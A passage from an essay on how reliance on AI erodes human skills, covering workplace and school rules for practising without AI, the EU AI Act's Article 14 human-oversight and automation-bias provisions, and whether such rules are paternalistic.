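A yearly test on old figures might take her half a day, and someone would also have to set and mark it. It wouldn't reduce accuracy for her managers, because nobody would act on her answers. Testing without tools has a different drawback in schools. A student with dyslexia may do badly without a spelling checker, which she will have for the rest of her life, so she should be allowed to use one in any exam that isn't about spelling.

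### Workplace rules and Article 14

If only one analyst keeps practising by hand, she may lose a promotion to a colleague who doesn't. A company can prevent this by applying the same rule to everyone, for example that whoever signs a report must first write her own explanation. There is little good evidence on such rules. Companies could also stop setting targets for using AI, a useful change that takes no time. Schooling describes a survey of 2,500 workers and IT leaders, commissioned by a company that sells AI-enabled software. Half of the employees said they relied too much on AI, and six in ten respondents felt pressure to use it.

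The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets rules for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

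These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems on the market before those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

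Even then, the article won't require anyone to practise. A hospital could meet the awareness duty without knowing whether its doctors can still read a scan without AI. Awareness may not achieve much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Another article requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. That requirement could matter more if regulators take competence to include being able to do the task unaided.

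Much will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the software displays a warning about automation bias. But someone has to give doctors cases where the software is wrong to find out whether they overrule it.

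The article is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. This roughly doubles the checking time, and it catches more errors only if the second person doesn't simply trust the first.

### Whether this is paternalism or nostalgia

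People tend to overvalue the skills they happened to learn. Adults who spent years learning handwriting or Latin often thought children would do badly without it, and people who grew up writing their own essays may be making the same mistake. One way to check is to imagine that nobody has the skill yet and ask whether it would be worth teaching. Hospitals would still want to train some people to read scans, at least while AI makes mistakes that those people can catch. A company probably wouldn't train anyone to copy sales figures by hand.

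The charge of paternalism is more serious. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that an adult's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel her. By that standard, nobody should stop the analyst from having AI write her condolence letters, even if both she and the letters are worse for it.

But a limit she sets for herself isn't paternalistic, because she chose it. She might, for example, ask her software to hide AI's answer until she has written her own. A supplier could also make this the default and let her turn it off. That puts mild pressure on her, and it is easiest to defend when most users would choose the setting if they thought about it, as many of the chess players seem to have done.

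Professional duties aren't paternalistic either, because they protect other people. A hospital that makes its radiologists practise reading scans without AI is protecting patients, and a radiologist who objects can find work that doesn't put patients at risk. This justification covers only skills that patients need. The employer should also provide the time to practise, since otherwise radiologists give up their own time for a safeguard that benefits everyone else.

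Mill accepted that children need paternalistic rules. A twelve-year-old can't judge what she will want at thirty, and saving an hour on an essay isn't worth closing off careers she hasn't heard of yet. Some older students want limits themselves. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 49 essays about AI and learning by students at three German-speaking Swiss schools (median age 17). In 80% of the essays, students linked relying on AI with thinking less, and just over half described some way for AI to support their thinking, such as asking questions or holding back the answer. The sample is small, and students writing for school may say what they think adults want to hear.

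Going by the Chinese study, such rules might add about 19 minutes to each homework assignment. They will also lower practice scores, which is a reason not to grade practice too heavily. Guided tutors may reduce both effects by giving hints without answers. The rules should loosen as children get older, partly because an open future now includes jobs that require using AI well.

Governments have a bad record of deciding who is fit to take part in politics. Officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to stop Black citizens from voting. That record is a reason not to extend the democratic argument to rules for adults, even though citizens who can't judge a political claim may harm everyone when they vote. A government worried about democratic skills can pay for schools, adult classes and local assemblies where people argue with one another, without making anyone prove they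 can reason unaided.
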